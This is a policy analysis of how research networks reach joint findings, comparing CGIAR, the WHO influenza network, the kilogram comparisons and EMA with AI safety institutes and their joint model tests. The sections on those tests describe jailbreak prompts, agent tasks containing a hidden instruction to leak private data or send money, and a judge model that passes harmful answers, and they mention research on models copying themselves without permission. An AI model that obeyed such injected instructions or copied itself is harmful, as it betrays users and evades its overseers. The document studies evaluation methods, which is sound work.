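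Their definition covers soil and water management as well as breeding, so this is less of a return to the 1960s than it sounds. It would mainly exclude work such as policy research that is not tied to a farming technology. Fowler and Coffey say that CGIAR's newer activities have had limited impact, but they offer no measurements to support this. The World Bank's evaluators also lacked such measurements in 2003. This lack of evidence does not show that the activities had no effect.

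CGIAR (2025) shows how the current portfolio compares. The first two columns of figures give each subject's share of the pooled budget, as planned in December 2025. The last gives its share of the projects that funders agreed with individual centres, counting only each centre's largest projects and their value over their whole duration:

| Subject | Pooled, 2025 | Pooled, 2026 plan | Separate projects |
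|---|---|---|---|
| Crop breeding, farming methods, livestock and fish | 37% | 28% | 43% |
| Climate | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Gene banks | 12% | 15% | 2% |
| All other programmes | 45% | 48% | 40% |

The plan cut the breeding programme by 40%, the most that CGIAR's rules for the year allowed, and raised the climate programme by 26%. In pooled funding, at least, CGIAR was moving further from what Fowler and Coffey recommend. But funders who chose their own projects put much more of their money into production, and by April 2026 they had earmarked enough extra money for breeding to restore it almost to its 2025 level. Earmarking was now moving CGIAR back towards crop research, after helping to move it away in the 1990s. Fowler and Coffey want donors to give at least 75% of their money as general support, which would leave CGIAR freer to set priorities but would not guarantee that it chose the ones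 they prefer.

### Four tests for drift

The history of CGIAR suggests four questions for telling agenda drift from a legitimate revision:

| Question | Sign of a revision | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | A body responsible for the whole programme | Many funders or managers, each deciding separately |
| On what evidence? | A review completed before the decision | The hope of new money |
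| What was dropped? | A published list | Nothing officially, while older work shrinks |
| Were the reasons published? | Yes, in enough detail to dispute | No, only the new name or budget |

The donors decided on the expansion of 1987–91 together and had an expert review, but they settled on forestry before the review was complete. They did not decide which existing research to reduce to make room for the new subjects. Adding forestry was a revision, though a hasty one, but the later decline of productivity research looks much more like drift.

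CGIAR did better in 2025, when it divided untied money among its programmes largely according to their projected results, such as higher farm incomes and more affordable diets. It also published a list of what each programme had stopped and started. For instance, the climate programme ended analyses of climate risk that had "no defined user", and the breeding programme did not fund its lower-priority crop varieties.

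The evidence was weaker than the procedure. The model behind the projections starts from the results each programme intends to achieve by 2030, so an over-optimistic programme can look more valuable than a cautious one. It also assumes that prices stay the same when harvests grow, though larger harvests usually make food cheaper. A change of agenda can therefore pass all four tests and still be a mistake. CGIAR disclosed the model's limitations, so critics such as Fowler and Coffey can argue with the result.

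### Britain's institute turns to security

AI safety institutes have changed faster than CGIAR. In February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but also that it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

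*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is more critical. It counts two changes of mandate in the institute's first 15 months and argues that leaving out bias, discrimination and wider harms to society raises doubts about whose concerns the institute serves. It also points out that ministers created the institute without legislation, so they can also change its scope without it. These are one analyst's judgements, but the legal point is important because a directorate of a government department has to do what its minister decides, whereas a centre in CGIAR could refuse a reform for years.

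AISI's published research changed less than its name. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. AISI was still studying cyberattacks in November 2026, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. It also continued to work on subjects that the word "security" hardly suggests. It launched the Alignment Project five months after the change of name, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered whether models could copy themselves to other computers without permission. The report also discussed political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so the institute had not given up every social question.

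Kyle was therefore right that little would change for most of AISI's work. The clearest loss was research on bias. Judged by the four tests, this was an open decision by someone with the authority to make it, and the government said what it was leaving out. The decision is hard to assess because the government did not publish a study of why bias deserved less attention than crime, but that omission is not enough to count as drift.

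### From safety institute to CAISI

The American institute changed more. In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI would test models for what the Commerce Department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of rival countries and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

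The institute already tested models for dangerous abilities, but promoting the interests of American companies abroad was a new job. Its publications reflect the change. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart issued joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI's first major evaluation, in September 2025, was of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared their performance, cost and security with those of American models and measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published their joint study of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

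CAISI was still examining American models. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2025 that it had helped them find security weaknesses in their systems. But a reader of its published evaluations would have learned more about the dangers of Chinese models than of American ones. A government choosing between the two would need results for both under the same conditions.

A minister announced the new mandate and gave reasons for it, so the change was not drift. The mandate is risky because it gives CAISI an interest in the results. An institute whose tasks include helping American industry may find it harder to persuade other countries that its comparisons are fair, even when its tests are sound.

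### The Network's new name

After its members met in San Diego in December 2025, the Network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the change as a sign of a shift in emphasis from institutional safety frameworks toward rigorous and comparable methods.

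The new name suited members that no longer called themselves safety institutes, but it also described much of what the Network already did. Two of its four original areas of joint work were testing practice and the interpretation of results. The other two, safety research and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development, do not appear in the new name. Members may still work on them, and observers would have to look at the Network's future projects to tell whether it has dropped them.

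The guidance of July 2026 and the Anglo-American study of Kimi K3 suggest that the Network has kept more of its purpose than some observers thought, although only two of its ten members took part in the study. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* had called the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing.

### The Alan Turing Institute

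With AISI and CAISI, ministers were changing parts of their own departments. The Alan Turing Institute in London, by contrast, is a charity with its own trustees. Five universities and a government research council founded it in 2015 as a national institute for data science. It added AI to its remit in 2017, and more universities joined later. Most of its researchers have held university posts, so it is a network much like those some countries use for AI evaluation.

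In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking for the institute to put defence and national security at the centre of its work. He also called for changes in its leadership and warned that the government, which had promised the institute £100 million over five years, might review its long-term funding. In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates British charities, that the institute was in danger of collapse. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September.

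The institute gave defence a larger role and closed, completed or spun out dozens of projects that did not fit its new direction. This was a change of emphasis, since the institute already had a defence programme and planned to continue some work on health and the environment. The change also had reasonable arguments in its favour. A national institute that spreads its money over many small projects may achieve less than one with a few large programmes, and universities can continue much of the other research.

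It is hard to say whether Kyle or the trustees decided to change the institute's priorities. Kyle made his request openly and gave national security as the reason, so the change was not drift. The trustees were legally responsible for the priorities, but they had to consider his request knowing that the institute might lose its main source of money if they refused. If they would have chosen the same priorities without that threat, the minister only hastened a revision. Otherwise, the change was funding capture, even though the funder was an elected government with a legitimate interest in defence.

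## How do networks of laboratories reach one official finding?

CGIAR's centres can leave a disagreement unsettled for years because nobody is waiting for a single answer from them. Some other networks have to give one. Vaccine makers need to know which influenza viruses to grow, manufacturers need a kilogram in Japan to match a kilogram in Germany, and a drug company needs to know whether its drug is approved. The laboratories and agencies that provide these answers run themselves, as CGIAR's centres do.

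### The WHO influenza network

Influenza viruses change constantly, so a vaccine that works well one winter may work badly the next. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network that tracks these changes. About 150 national influenza centres collect samples from patients. Seven collaborating centres, in cities including London, Melbourne, Tokyo, Beijing and Atlanta, analyse the viruses in more detail, and a few regulatory laboratories help standardise the vaccines.

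One of the viruses in the latest flu vaccines is called A/Darwin/1454/2025, after its type, the place where it was found, a laboratory number and the year. A local laboratory identifies the type of influenza in a swab from a patient, and some samples then go to a collaborating centre, normally the one in Melbourne for samples from northern Australia. Scientists there read the virus's genes and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine virus still block the new one. The antibodies usually come from infected ferrets, but the scientists also test blood from vaccinated people. If the antibodies work poorly, the vaccine may need to change.

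WHO brings the experts together every February and September. At the meeting that opened on 21 September 2026, they had to analyse the circulating viruses, recommend the contents of the southern hemisphere's 2027 vaccine, and decide whether new candidate vaccines were needed against any animal viruses in case of a pandemic (WHO, 2026). On 25 September, WHO held a three-hour session in Lyon to present the result to regulators and vaccine makers. The agenda also covered the supply of the viruses and reagents that companies need to start production (WHO, 2026).

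The heads of the collaborating centres and regulatory laboratories make the recommendation, normally by consensus, and manufacturers have no part in the decision. The recommendation doesn't bind governments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asked its own experts to consider WHO's data in March 2026 and revised its advice that May in *Amended EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition* (2026).

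Governments pay for their own national centres and for most of the work of the collaborating centres. WHO pays for coordination. Under a 2011 agreement, companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs and tests also give WHO about $28 million a year, mainly for pandemic preparedness.

### A virus that arrived after the deadline

The experts chose the vaccine viruses for the northern winter of 2025–26 at a four-day meeting in February 2025, according to WHO's *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2025). A new group of H3N2 viruses, called subclade K, appeared that July or August. It soon became the most common influenza virus in the world, and several countries had an earlier and more intense season than usual.

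The vaccine took two more meetings to catch up:

| Meeting | Season | H3N2 virus for vaccines grown in eggs |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Northern, 2025–26 | A/Croatia/10136RV/2023 |
| September 2025 | Southern, 2026 | A/Singapore/GP20238/2024 |
| February 2026 | Northern, 2026–27 | A/Darwin/1454/2025 (subclade K) |
| September 2026 | Southern, 2027 | A/Darwin/1454/2025 (subclade K) |

The February 2025 choice missed subclade K because the virus was not yet circulating, so no laboratory could have found it. By September 2025 it was spreading, but WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) still named an older H3N2 virus. WHO changed its recommendation five months later, in *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026). People in the northern hemisphere therefore had to wait until autumn 2026, more than a year after the virus appeared, for a vaccine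 designed to match it.

In November 2025 the UK Health Security Agency estimated that the older vaccine still reduced hospital attendances for influenza by 70–75% among children and 30–40% among adults, which is within the usual range.

A later deadline would let the experts see more data, but manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses. In 2019, when two groups of H3N2 viruses were competing, WHO's experts postponed their H3N2 choice by a month, which left manufacturers less time. The delay did not produce a better match. The experts picked a virus from the group that was then growing fast in the United States, but most of the H3N2 viruses found there the following winter belonged to the other group.

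### The American withdrawal

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, which it did a year later. The withdrawal threatened the influenza network directly, because the collaborating centre in Atlanta is part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US government agency.

The immediate effects were smaller than many scientists had feared. CDC staff joined the February 2025 meeting by video. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, then cancelled the public meeting at which outside advisers usually discuss the strains, but chose the same strains as WHO. Both of WHO's 2026 meetings also produced recommendations on time. The latest list includes viruses from Missouri and Pennsylvania, according to *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

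Those two viruses are weak evidence that American cooperation has survived, because laboratories collected both in 2025, before the withdrawal took effect. The network can still reach a decision without the Atlanta centre, since other collaborating centres can do the same kind of analysis. But they cannot replace samples from American patients. If fewer of those samples arrive, the experts will still make a recommendation every February and September, and the harm may become visible only when they miss a new strain.

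### How measurement institutes compare results

Most countries have a national measurement institute, which maintains the standards that other laboratories use to check their scales, clocks and thermometers. In 1999 the institutes agreed to recognise one another's standards and calibration certificates. They wanted to give governments a sound technical basis for agreements on trade and regulation, according to the text of the arrangement, CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). The CIPM is an international committee that supervises the network's hub, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. BIPM (2026) reports that institutes from more than 100 countries, which together account for about 98% of the world's GDP, now take part.

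Institutes earn recognition under the arrangement by measuring the same thing and publishing the results. The arrangement is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the rules. One institute, called the pilot, writes the protocol, organises the comparison and normally pays for doing so, while the others pay for their own measurements. The protocol covers, for example, how to handle the object and report the result. It does not require institutes to use the same method, because the purpose is to compare what each one can do.

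Each institute must send its result and a detailed estimate of its uncertainty within six weeks of finishing its measurements. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check its arithmetic, without saying whether the figure seems too high or too low, or by how much. If the institute finds no error, the result stands. An institute can withdraw a bad result only if something outside its control, such as damage to the object, caused the problem.

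### The E score

Two careful laboratories will rarely get exactly the same number. To judge whether they really disagree, measurement scientists often use a score:

E = (*x* − *X*)/√(*U*² + *V*²)

Here *x* is the laboratory's result and *X* is an independent reference result. *U* and *V* are their expanded uncertainties, margins wide enough to include the true value about 95% of the time. The formula divides the difference between the results by the margin expected for that difference. The *Chemical Proficiency Testing Statistical Manual* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, accepts scores between −1 and 1 and treats any other score as a disagreement.

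Suppose an AI institute finds that a model succeeds at 62% of a set of tasks, give or take 6 percentage points, while a reference team gets 50%, give or take 4. Then:

E = (62 − 50)/√(6² + 4²) = 12/7.21 = 1.66

The stated uncertainties do not easily explain a gap this large, so the two teams should look for a difference in their prompts, time limits or scoring. The score does not show which team is wrong.

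Checking only whether the two ranges overlap would be less reliable. If the institute had found 59%, its range of 53–65% would have overlapped with the reference team's 46–54%. But E would still be 1.25, because both teams are unlikely to be near the edges of their ranges, in opposite directions, at the same time.

The score has weaknesses too. A laboratory can avoid a bad score by claiming a large uncertainty. If the institute in the first example had reported 62% give or take 12 points, E would have been 0.95. The measurement institutes therefore have to justify their uncertainties in detail. Even when two sound results have accurate uncertainties, chance puts E outside the accepted range a little under 5% of the time. If ten institutes each had an independent comparison, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 37%.

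### Ten institutes and one kilogram

Until 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. It is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, so any institute with the right equipment can produce its own kilogram. Some institutes do this by balancing a weight against an electromagnetic force, and others by working out the number of atoms in a sphere of very pure silicon.

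In 2024 and early 2025, ten institutes used these methods to measure their own weights, then sent the weights to the BIPM for comparison. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *CCM.M-K8.2024 Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, calculated a reference value from nine of the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The tenth result, from Taiwan's institute, did not count towards the reference value because Taiwan is not a full member of the BIPM.

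Canada's institute, the NRC, came out 20.2 micrograms above the reference value, and the expanded uncertainty of that difference was 19.8 micrograms. Its E score was therefore 1.02, just over the limit. This calculation needs a different version of the formula, because the NRC's own result had helped to set the reference value and pulled it towards the NRC. The expected gap is therefore smaller, and one has to subtract *V*² instead of adding it:

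| | Expected margin (micrograms) | E |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly treating the reference as independent | √(23.6² + 12.8²) = 26.8 | 0.75 |
| Allowing for the NRC's contribution | √(23.6² − 12.8²) = 19.8 | 1.02 |

The ordinary formula would have hidden the disagreement. But a score of 1.02 is little cause for concern, and the ten results passed a statistical test of overall consistency.

China's institute had sent two weights, and the results for them differed by 195 micrograms. Its staff rechecked their work and found nothing wrong. Stock and colleagues suggest that one weight's mass may have changed after the first measurement, but they could not establish a clear cause. The institute agreed to leave that weight out and stayed in the comparison with the other. This was sensible, but it relied on a guess that the discrepancy came from the weight and not the laboratory.

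Comparisons also differ in how they treat outliers. The reference value for the kilogram still included the NRC's result, while *CCM.D-K1.2023*, a comparison of volume and density measurements, excluded two laboratories with scores above 1. The arrangement's temperature committee, the CCT, has called the official guidance on reference values "terse, ambiguous and under-determined".

### Agreeing on a value before the results agree

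The institutes' kilograms do not yet agree well enough for each country to rely on its own. In 2017, eight measurements of the Planck constant differed by more than their uncertainties could explain. The committee on mass therefore asked the institutes to use a common "consensus value" until their results became consistent.

Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, explain how the committee set the latest consensus value. The last three comparisons had put the kilogram 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 micrograms below the value based on the old metal cylinder, an average of 14.9. The previous consensus value was 7 micrograms below. The committee limits each change to 5 micrograms to spare users sudden jumps, so it set the new value at 12 micrograms below, effective 1 March 2026.

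The official kilogram thus differs from the best estimate by 2.9 micrograms. This does little harm, because the committee attaches an uncertainty of 20 micrograms to the official value. The committee can also safely change the official value slowly, because the true value stays the same. A similar limit on changes to the influenza vaccine would be dangerous, because the virus keeps changing.

The consensus value lets industry use the same kilogram even though the institutes' results differ. Those results remain public, and the CCM, the committee on mass, has asked the institutes to investigate the differences.

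If the institutes in any comparison cannot settle a dispute, the CIPM decides. The network can also act against a member whose results do not support what it claims to be able to measure. The member's regional organisation has 90 days to produce a plan to fix the problem. If the problem remains six months after it was discovered, the network suspends the relevant entries in its public list of members' capabilities. CGIAR's hub has no similar way to withdraw recognition from one weak piece of a centre's work.

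### How Europe assesses a new medicine

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the European Union usually applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency employs few of the scientists who assess the evidence. Its committee on human medicines, which has a member from each EU country, picks two members to lead separate teams, each usually drawn from the member's national agency. The teams first examine the company's data separately, and other committee members then review their conclusions.

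The committee has 210 days to give an opinion on whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. This limit excludes the time the company takes to answer questions, so the process often takes more than a year. The committee tries to reach a consensus but can decide by majority vote, and EMA publishes the reasons of members who disagree. The opinion goes to the European Commission, which makes the legally binding decision.

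The company pays EMA a fee for the assessment, and EMA passes part of it on to the national agencies. Fees provide most of EMA's income, so the agency depends on the industry it assesses. However, the company cannot choose its assessors, and it owes the fee even if the assessment is negative.

A company can dispute the committee's recommendation, as Eisai did over its Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. Eisai applied for approval in January 2023, and in July 2024 the committee recommended refusal because the drug slowed the disease only slightly and could cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Eisai asked for a re-examination, for which the rules require a new lead assessor.

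The second assessment excluded people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4, who have the highest risk of these side effects. Among the remaining treated patients, 8.9% had brain swelling, compared with 12.6% of all treated patients. In November 2024 the committee recommended approving the drug for people with early Alzheimer's disease who don't have two copies of the variant, under strict conditions. The Commission then asked the committee to consider new safety information. The committee kept its recommendation, and the Commission approved the drug in April 2025.

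One can see this as a system correcting itself or as a committee giving in to a persistent company. The change in the patient group supports the first view, since the committee was answering a different question the second time. But the benefit was still small, and approval left national health systems to decide whether the drug was worth its price.

### What the three systems share

All three systems have a fixed question, a deadline, a common protocol, specialised roles and a recipient who is expected to use the result:

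| | Influenza vaccine | Kilogram | European medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which viruses should the next vaccine contain? | How far is each institute from the reference value? | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? |
| Deadline | February and September | Six weeks after an institute finishes measuring | 210 days, with pauses |
| Common protocol | Shared genetic and antibody tests | Written plan for handling and comparing the weights | Standard application and assessment reports |
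| Specialised roles | National centres collect, collaborating centres analyse | Institutes measure, the pilot compares | Two teams assess, the committee gives an opinion |
| Recipient | Regulators and vaccine makers | National measurement institutes | European Commission |

The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how agencies without a common question and protocol can leave politicians and courts with two conflicting official findings. In March 2015 WHO's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the EU's food safety agency concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. Both agencies had expert panels and published their reasoning. But the cancer agency considered commercial weedkillers as well as glyphosate itself and relied on publicly available studies, while the food agency assessed only glyphosate and also used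 unpublished company studies.

These differences explain only part of the conflict, because the two agencies also interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. A shared protocol would have made the source of the disagreement easier to find, but the agencies might still have disagreed.

The five features also do not guarantee a correct or timely finding. The influenza network had all of them in February 2025 and still recommended a vaccine that did not match the virus that spread that winter. The network had to meet a deadline for its recommendation to be useful to manufacturers, so the recommendation would be out of date if the virus changed afterward.

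In the European system, the recipient of a finding can also delay acting on it. In 2014 the Commission temporarily approved Translarna, a drug for a rare muscle disease, on condition that its maker provide more evidence. In September 2023 EMA's committee found that the new evidence did not confirm a benefit and recommended ending the approval. The company asked for a re-examination, which reached the same conclusion. The Commission sent the matter back, and the committee confirmed its view twice more. The Commission did not end the approval until March 2025, 18 months after the committee's first recommendation. The delay had reasons, including a campaign to keep the drug by families who believed it was helping their children.

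Three successful networks and a few failures cannot prove that the five features cause success. The networks may work mainly because their users must have an answer. Vaccine makers have to start growing some virus in the spring, and a company cannot sell its new drug across the EU until the Commission decides. That pressure gives members a reason to keep to the timetable and accept a result they dislike, even where no law requires them to, as in the measurement institutes' arrangement.

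## What have the AI institutes' joint tests shown?

Nobody has been waiting for the results of the Network's joint tests the way vaccine makers wait for WHO's recommendation. The members ran the tests mainly to learn how to measure AI systems together. They have published three exercises:

| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
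| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Main tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, two cyber benchmarks | 156 tasks per language, 119 cyber tasks |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |

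Today's models are far more capable than those tested, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The exercises are still a good record of what goes wrong when institutes in different countries try to measure the same thing.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to be informative about good models. That did not matter for a trial of the process. The results on those two were as follows:

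| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths problems, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When the scores differed, they shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how much the model was allowed to write and how the software picked out its final answer. If a government had required 92% accuracy, the model would have failed on Singapore's first score and passed on the other two teams' scores.

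The reading test contained no such error. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, to test whether the model makes one up. The American team wrote detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first. The British team gave only basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four examples to these. The gap of more than nine points between the British and American scores is many times their stated margins of error, but neither score is wrong. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what a skilled user could get.

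Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. However, the team gave the model examples of reasoning in English even when testing other languages, which may explain some of the gap.

### Ten languages and one automated judge

For the language exercise, members translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

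*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Privacy safeguards, however, were weaker in English than in other languages.

A third model, the judge, marked each answer as acceptable or not. Speakers of each language then checked the answers and disagreed with the judge on more than 5% of them in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model suggested getting legal advice but also explained what the test would need.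 The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

Japan's institute published the counts for 400 prompts, which show why a single disagreement rate can mislead:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
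| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge was wrong about acceptability for 59 of the 800 answers, or 7%, but it missed more than half of the 111 unacceptable ones. Relying on it would have put Model 1's rate of unacceptable answers at 10% instead of 20%. More institutes using the same judge would have repeated its errors. The Japanese reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, so the true disagreement may have been larger.

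Translation caused other problems. Canada's institute wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but assessed the answers under Canadian law. One prompt was written as if T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* were still under copyright, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. In part of the Japanese test, 62% of the answers came back in English, so the "Japanese" results partly measured the models' English. Reviewers also had different standards. When a French reviewer and an English one read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to use. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

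For the cybersecurity part, the UK tested Mistral Large on an internal French benchmark and on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. With the pilot in mind, the members agreed on the prompts before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved them time comparing and interpreting the results.

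### Testing agents

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email program, to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise. In Singapore's part, some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's private data or money to a stranger. A third kind left out details the agent needed to act safely. Singapore simulated all the tools, so no real money or data was at risk.

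One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Both rates were far below those in the language exercise, and Seah and colleagues suggest that models may be less safe as agents than in conversation. That may be true, but the two exercises' pass rates measure different things. In some of the harmless tasks, an agent that could not use its tools counted as a failure, just like one that leaked a password. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some of the low pass rates could therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than unsafe behavior.

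The comparison between languages is also weak. Singapore ran each test only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The members also had to translate the tools. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool's records, the agent would search for a name that was not there.

Two models served as judges this time. According to UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The tasks were harder to judge than chat answers, and Singapore had kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main sheets, which may have reduced agreement. Humans also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a doctor personal data that includes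 the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran the same baseline, to check that their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings. They used Cybench and a set of 79 easier tasks called Intercode. After the pilot, one might have expected large effects, but most of the changes made little difference:

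| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| A different benchmark | The largest effect of all |
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Doubling the limit on text processed per attempt | Almost none |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| More randomness in the model's output | Worse results for one model, little change for the other |

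These findings come from two models that could solve few of the harder tasks. Extra time does not help a model that is stuck, but it may help a more capable one. The agents also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their measured success rates may be too low.

Seah and colleagues write that randomness harmed the model they call E, but UK AISI's summary attributes the effect to Model F. The detailed results support E, so the labels in the summary are probably swapped.

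### Who designed the tests, and who ran them?

After the pilot, the members increasingly divided the work. Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in each exercise, producing 29 records covering ten members in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third. They distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, model access, data and money that the test needs.

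| Institute | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed a new part | Exercises it led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US and Japan (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | None |
| France | 1 | 2 | None |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | None |
| EU AI Office | 1 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. The reports mention no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Seven of the 29 records list no role because the pilot's report named only its three leads.

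Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In the language exercise, its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the agent exercise, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Kenya did not run models in the agent exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The institutes of Australia, France and South Korea, which also did not lead the exercise, contributed substantially to its design and ran models.

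Adan and colleagues therefore divide design authority further. Kenya had authority over content, because it contributed tasks, but not over the framework (the rules for scoring and analysis). If its staff thought the judge was too lenient about a particular scam in Kiswahili, they could mark the answers differently and explain why. But they would need Singapore's help, or their own access to the models and computers, to change the judge's instructions and rerun the test.

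The EU AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But Adan and colleagues found no record that it designed any part of them.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found similar divisions. African teams that designed a project but depended on others' infrastructure had at most partial independence. The team behind AfroBench, for instance, built a benchmark covering 64 African languages but relied on temporary credits from Google and OpenAI to run it. Only two projects reached high independence, and both controlled their own infrastructure. Adan and colleagues concede that this link is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

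Control did not always require much money. One of the two independent projects, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips. The other had no dedicated funding and used university computers and paid cloud services. In a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, researchers in Barcelona analysed the data on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals supplied the scans but had no documented part in the study's design or analysis.

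The main weakness of this research is that it relies on published documents, which, as Adan and colleagues warn, cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. Canada, a rich country, may have preferred to contribute its language skills, and so may Kenya. The report may also have left out some of the roles that institutes played. Adan and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they call Kenya's part in both exercises "extractive collaboration", a label that by their own rule would also apply to Canada's part.

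They also point out that automated scoring in the agent exercise was worst in the languages of participants with the least control. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors, and the language exercise gives a reason to doubt that it did. In that exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan was a co-lead and ran its own tests. Kiswahili was among the four languages with disagreement of 5% or less.

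Having one institute run most of the tests made technical sense. The pilot had shown how easily three teams could get different scores from the same model, and using one platform avoids this. But it also removes a check on errors. In the pilot, Singapore's faulty score stood out because two other teams had tested the same model. If Singapore had run the benchmark alone, its score of 89.9% might have gone unquestioned.

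### The guidance of July 2026

The Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), turns many of these lessons into advice. Published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, it is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have software or another model mark the answers.

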